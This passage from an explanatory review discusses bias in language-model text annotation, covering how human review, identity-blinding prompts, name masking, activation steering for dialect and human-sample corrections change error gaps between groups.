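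These rates can be used to estimate what review does to a group gap. If a model mislabels a share $e$ of the texts about a group, and reviewers accept a share $u$ of its wrong labels and reject a share $o$ of its correct ones, the final error rate is

$$E = e\,u + (1-e)\,o$$

Suppose the model mislabels 5% of texts about men and 20% of texts about women. Reviewers miss 69% of its errors, as in the hardest category, and wrongly change 10% of its correct labels. The final error rates are about 13% for men and 22% for women. The gap shrinks from 15 points to about 9, mainly because the labels for men got worse. If the reviewers share the assumption about women behind the model's errors and miss 90% of the errors in those texts, the gap is still about 13 points.

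Suggestions can also affect the labels that researchers use to evaluate a model. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 crowdworkers to identify themes in conversations about community issues, such as why people hesitated to get vaccinated. Some workers saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, and others saw no suggestions. The suggestions didn't save time, but workers felt more confident and often adopted them, which changed how frequently each theme appeared in the final labels. When the researchers used these labels as the correct answers, the models' measured performance rose significantly. A project will therefore overestimate a model if it tests the model against labels influenced by that model's suggestions, including on texts where the suggestion was a stereotype.

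### Telling a model to ignore identity

The simplest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt not to use race or gender. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B with 65 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, and wrote a blinded version of each case that mentioned neither.

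The instructions only partly reduced the gaps between groups. Both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen's preference for women persisted or grew. The table shows how far each model's answers were from its answers to the blinded cases, measured in logits (the logarithm of the odds of "yes"). A shift of 3.85 logits would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 98%.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
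|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. A prompt can therefore make a model treat groups more equally while also changing how often it says "yes" to everyone, and measuring only the gap between groups would miss that change. Similarly, some versions of the task made people stricter or more lenient in Duan and colleagues' experiments.

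Other evidence on such prompts is mixed. *Discrimination by LLMs* reports that they worked considerably better in GPT-4o than in the older GPT-3.5. But *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites research in which minor changes to a prompt shifted or even reversed the bias. In Wessel and colleagues' experiment on media bias, language models were more sensitive than people to changes of definition, so wording may matter more for models. A project team should test its exact prompt on matched texts from its own task.

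### Masking names, and what remains

A model's answer can't depend on a name that isn't in its input. When Christian and Mazor removed race and gender from a case and sent it to a fresh copy of the model, differences between groups disappeared by design. The fresh copy was essential because the answers were still far from the blinded ones (3.81 logits for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1) when the redacted case appeared in the same conversation as the original.

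A project should also do the redacting itself rather than leave it to the model. The researchers gave the models a tool for sending questions to a fresh copy of themselves, but the models used it in at most 30% of cases, even when told to ignore race and gender. GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of the questions it sent.

Masking also worked in the experiment with famous names, where replacing each name with a neutral marker stopped GPT-5.6 Luna from filling in occupations, ages and countries. A reminder that the person might only share a name with someone famous worked equally well, but it lowered Luna's accuracy for gender from 86% to 78% on texts that gave the person's gender through a pronoun. Masking raised accuracy on those texts to 100%, because the model relied on the pronoun once the name was gone.

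But masking names doesn't remove dialect, which had by far the larger effect in Törnberg's study. A project could translate the texts into Standard American English, but this would erase the writers' own language and might change the tone that annotators are supposed to label.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tests a remedy that leaves the text alone. Activation steering changes the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. The researchers compared these numbers for thousands of tweets in both dialects and calculated the average difference, which gives a direction $\hat{v}$. While the model worked, they added a small amount of it to the internal state $h$ in four of the model's layers:

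$$h' = h + \beta\,w\,\hat{v}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the overall strength and $w$ gives more weight to the layers that matter most for dialect. The share of tweets with the same sentiment label in both dialects rose by 4 to 14 percentage points, with Phi-4 going from 74% to 86%. Telling the models to treat the dialects as equivalent was less effective.

Even after steering, no model gave the same label to more than 86% of the pairs, which left much of the problem unsolved. The method also requires access to a model's internal workings, so most users of commercial models can't apply it.

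### Several perspectives, and a human sample

A project can ask a model to label each text from several points of view, for example as a younger and an older person, instead of hiding identity. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) tested whether this reproduces the average ratings of real age groups. They used GPT-5.2 and offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, the collection by Pei and Jurgens.

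Prompts that assigned GPT-5.2 an age and other traits mostly failed to produce reliable estimates of group averages. A good method should produce ranges that contain the true group average at least 90% of the time. With these prompts, the ranges contained it only 13% of the time, about the same as with a plain prompt (12%). Showing the model a few labelled examples raised this to 53%. For people aged 50 and over, the estimates based on assigned traits were off by 28 percentage points on average.

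Adding a small number of human labels solved most of the problem. In its simplest form, the correction is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(H_j - M_j\right)$$

The model labels all $N$ texts, and $M_i$ is its label for text $i$. People also label a random sample of $n$ texts, and $H_j$ is the human label for text $j$. The second term measures the model's average error and corrects the overall estimate by that amount. With corrections of this kind, the ranges contained the true average 95% of the time.

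Mehrotra and colleagues also developed a version that collects more human labels from the age groups the model represents worst. Compared with random sampling, this slightly reduced the average error for people over 50, from 5.6 to 5.2 points, but increased the error across all age groups from 3.9 to 6.0 points.

These groups were made up of annotators, not people in the texts. The same formula could correct a gap between posts about women and posts about men if a project sampled each kind separately. In an invented example, a model labels 40% of posts about women and 25% of posts about men as offensive. People then check a random sample of 200 posts of each kind, and they label 24 fewer posts about women and two fewer posts about men as offensive than the model did. The corrected rates are 28% and 24%, so most of the apparent gap came from the model.

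The correction changes the overall rates but not the individual labels, so it is more useful to a researcher comparing groups than to a moderator deciding about a single post. It also carries over any assumption the human annotators share. They should at least label their sample before they see the model's suggestions, so they don't copy its errors.
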